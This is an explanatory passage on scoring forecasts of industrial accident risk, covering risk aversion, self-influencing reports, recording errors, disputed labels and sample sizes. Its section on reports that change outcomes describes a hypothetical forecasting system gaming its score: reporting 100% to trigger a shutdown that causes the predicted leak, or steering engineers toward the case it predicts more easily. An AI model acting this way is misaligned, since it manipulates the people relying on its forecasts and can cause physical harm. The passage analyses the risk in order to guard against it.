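Risk aversion pulls reports the other way. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and earns $100 × (1 − Brier score), but values money by its square root, so a $50 loss matters more to them than a $50 gain. Their best report is then about 17%, because it raises their payment if the event happens, which is when they earn least. This matters mainly for people, since reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward.

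A lottery solves both problems in principle. The organiser offers one fixed prize, and each forecaster's chance of winning it increases linearly with their score relative to the average of the others' scores. Anyone who wants the prize should then try to maximise their expected score, whatever their attitude to risk. The drawback is that a mediocre forecaster will sometimes win.

### Reports that change the outcome

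A good warning can make itself look wrong. Suppose a valve has a 30% chance of failing, and engineers repair it if the reported risk exceeds 20%, which cuts the chance to 2%:

| Report | Repair? | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 30% | 0.288 |
| 21% | Yes | 2% | 0.056 |
| 30% | Yes | 2% | 0.098 |

No report matches the actual chance that results from making it. The system scores best by reporting a probability just high enough to trigger the repair, which is a good outcome here, but the same incentive could lead to a bad one. If a report above 50% triggered an emergency shutdown that always released some gas, a system asked about the chance of any leak could get a perfect score by reporting 100% and so causing a leak.

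Training on past incidents removes this incentive, because the report can't affect their outcomes. But the records still include the effects of earlier warnings. If crews usually repaired the valves that looked dangerous, the model learns the risk after the usual repairs, which is lower than the risk of doing nothing.

An evaluator can instead ask for two probabilities, one with the repair and one without, and score the one for the case that occurs. This works unless the report influences the choice to repair, in which case the system can steer the engineers towards the case it can predict more easily. Making the choice partly at random, and dividing the score by the probability of the choice made, makes the score proper again. But random choices would sometimes leave a dangerous valve unrepaired, which no score can justify, so there is no general remedy for live systems that warn of serious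 harm. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that need further work.

### Vague levels, disputed labels and late choices

A score uses the recorded outcome, so it rewards honest predictions of what will be recorded. If "serious" has no definition, the system has to predict what the person filling in the form will call serious. The evaluator can remove most of this problem by defining each level in measurable terms, such as tonnes released or people injured, before collecting reports.

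Recording errors matter most for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 0.1%, but clerks miss 10% of catastrophes and wrongly record 1% of other incidents as catastrophic. The recorded rate is then about 1.1%, and a system trained on these records will overstate the risk elevenfold. An evaluator who knows both error rates exactly can correct for them. In practice, a small mistake in estimating the 1% rate would be larger than the true 0.1%, so it is better to have several people check every incident recorded as a catastrophe, along with a sample of the rest.

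Dropping disputed cases can be just as harmful. Turtel and colleagues exclude questions that have no clear answer, which is reasonable if clear and unclear cases are equally risky. But if investigators argue over half of all catastrophes and none of the other incidents, dropping the disputed cases has the same effect as giving catastrophes half the weight of other outcomes, and a true risk of 2% appears to be about 1%.

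Evaluators can also spoil a proper score by choosing its weights after seeing the results. If forecasters expect heavier weights whenever something terrible has happened, they have a reason to exaggerate the probability of terrible outcomes. Even if they don't expect this, the ranking becomes less trustworthy. An evaluator who compares two equally good systems on five independent scores has a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Real scores overlap, so the chance is usually lower. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the weights, the level definitions and the rule for disputes in advance.

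### Too few catastrophes

Suppose one forecaster always gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, another always gives 2%, and one of them is right. The second gets the better logarithmic score if more than 1.44% of incidents become catastrophic. Under the Brier score, the cutoff is 1.5%.

If the true chance is 2%, the observed share in n incidents has a standard deviation of about 0.14/√n. For the right forecaster to win 95% of the time, the gap between 2% and the cutoff must be at least 1.645 standard deviations. This requires about 1,700 incidents with the logarithmic score and 2,100 with the Brier score. Fewer are enough if the true chance is 1%. With only 200 incidents and a true chance of 2%, the wrong forecaster gets the better logarithmic score nearly a quarter of the time.

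Showing that a system can tell the two risks apart is even harder. Suppose half of all incidents have a 1% chance of catastrophe and half have a 2% chance. One system reports each risk correctly, and another reports 1.5% every time. Under either score, it takes about 6,000 incidents for the first system to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second. If the risks are a tenth as large, all these incident counts grow about tenfold. The counts are also correct only if incidents are independent. Ten leaks with the same faulty valve design provide much less evidence than ten unrelated incidents.

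No scoring rule can make up for a lack of catastrophes in the data, but an evaluator can test part of the forecast with fewer incidents. Suppose a tenth of incidents become serious, and the dispute is whether 10% or 20% of those become catastrophic. About 150 serious incidents would be enough to tell. The evaluator can gather them from many plants without distorting the reports, as long as the system makes each forecast after the incident has become serious and before anyone knows how it will end. The evaluator still needs ordinary incidents to check how often a leak becomes serious.
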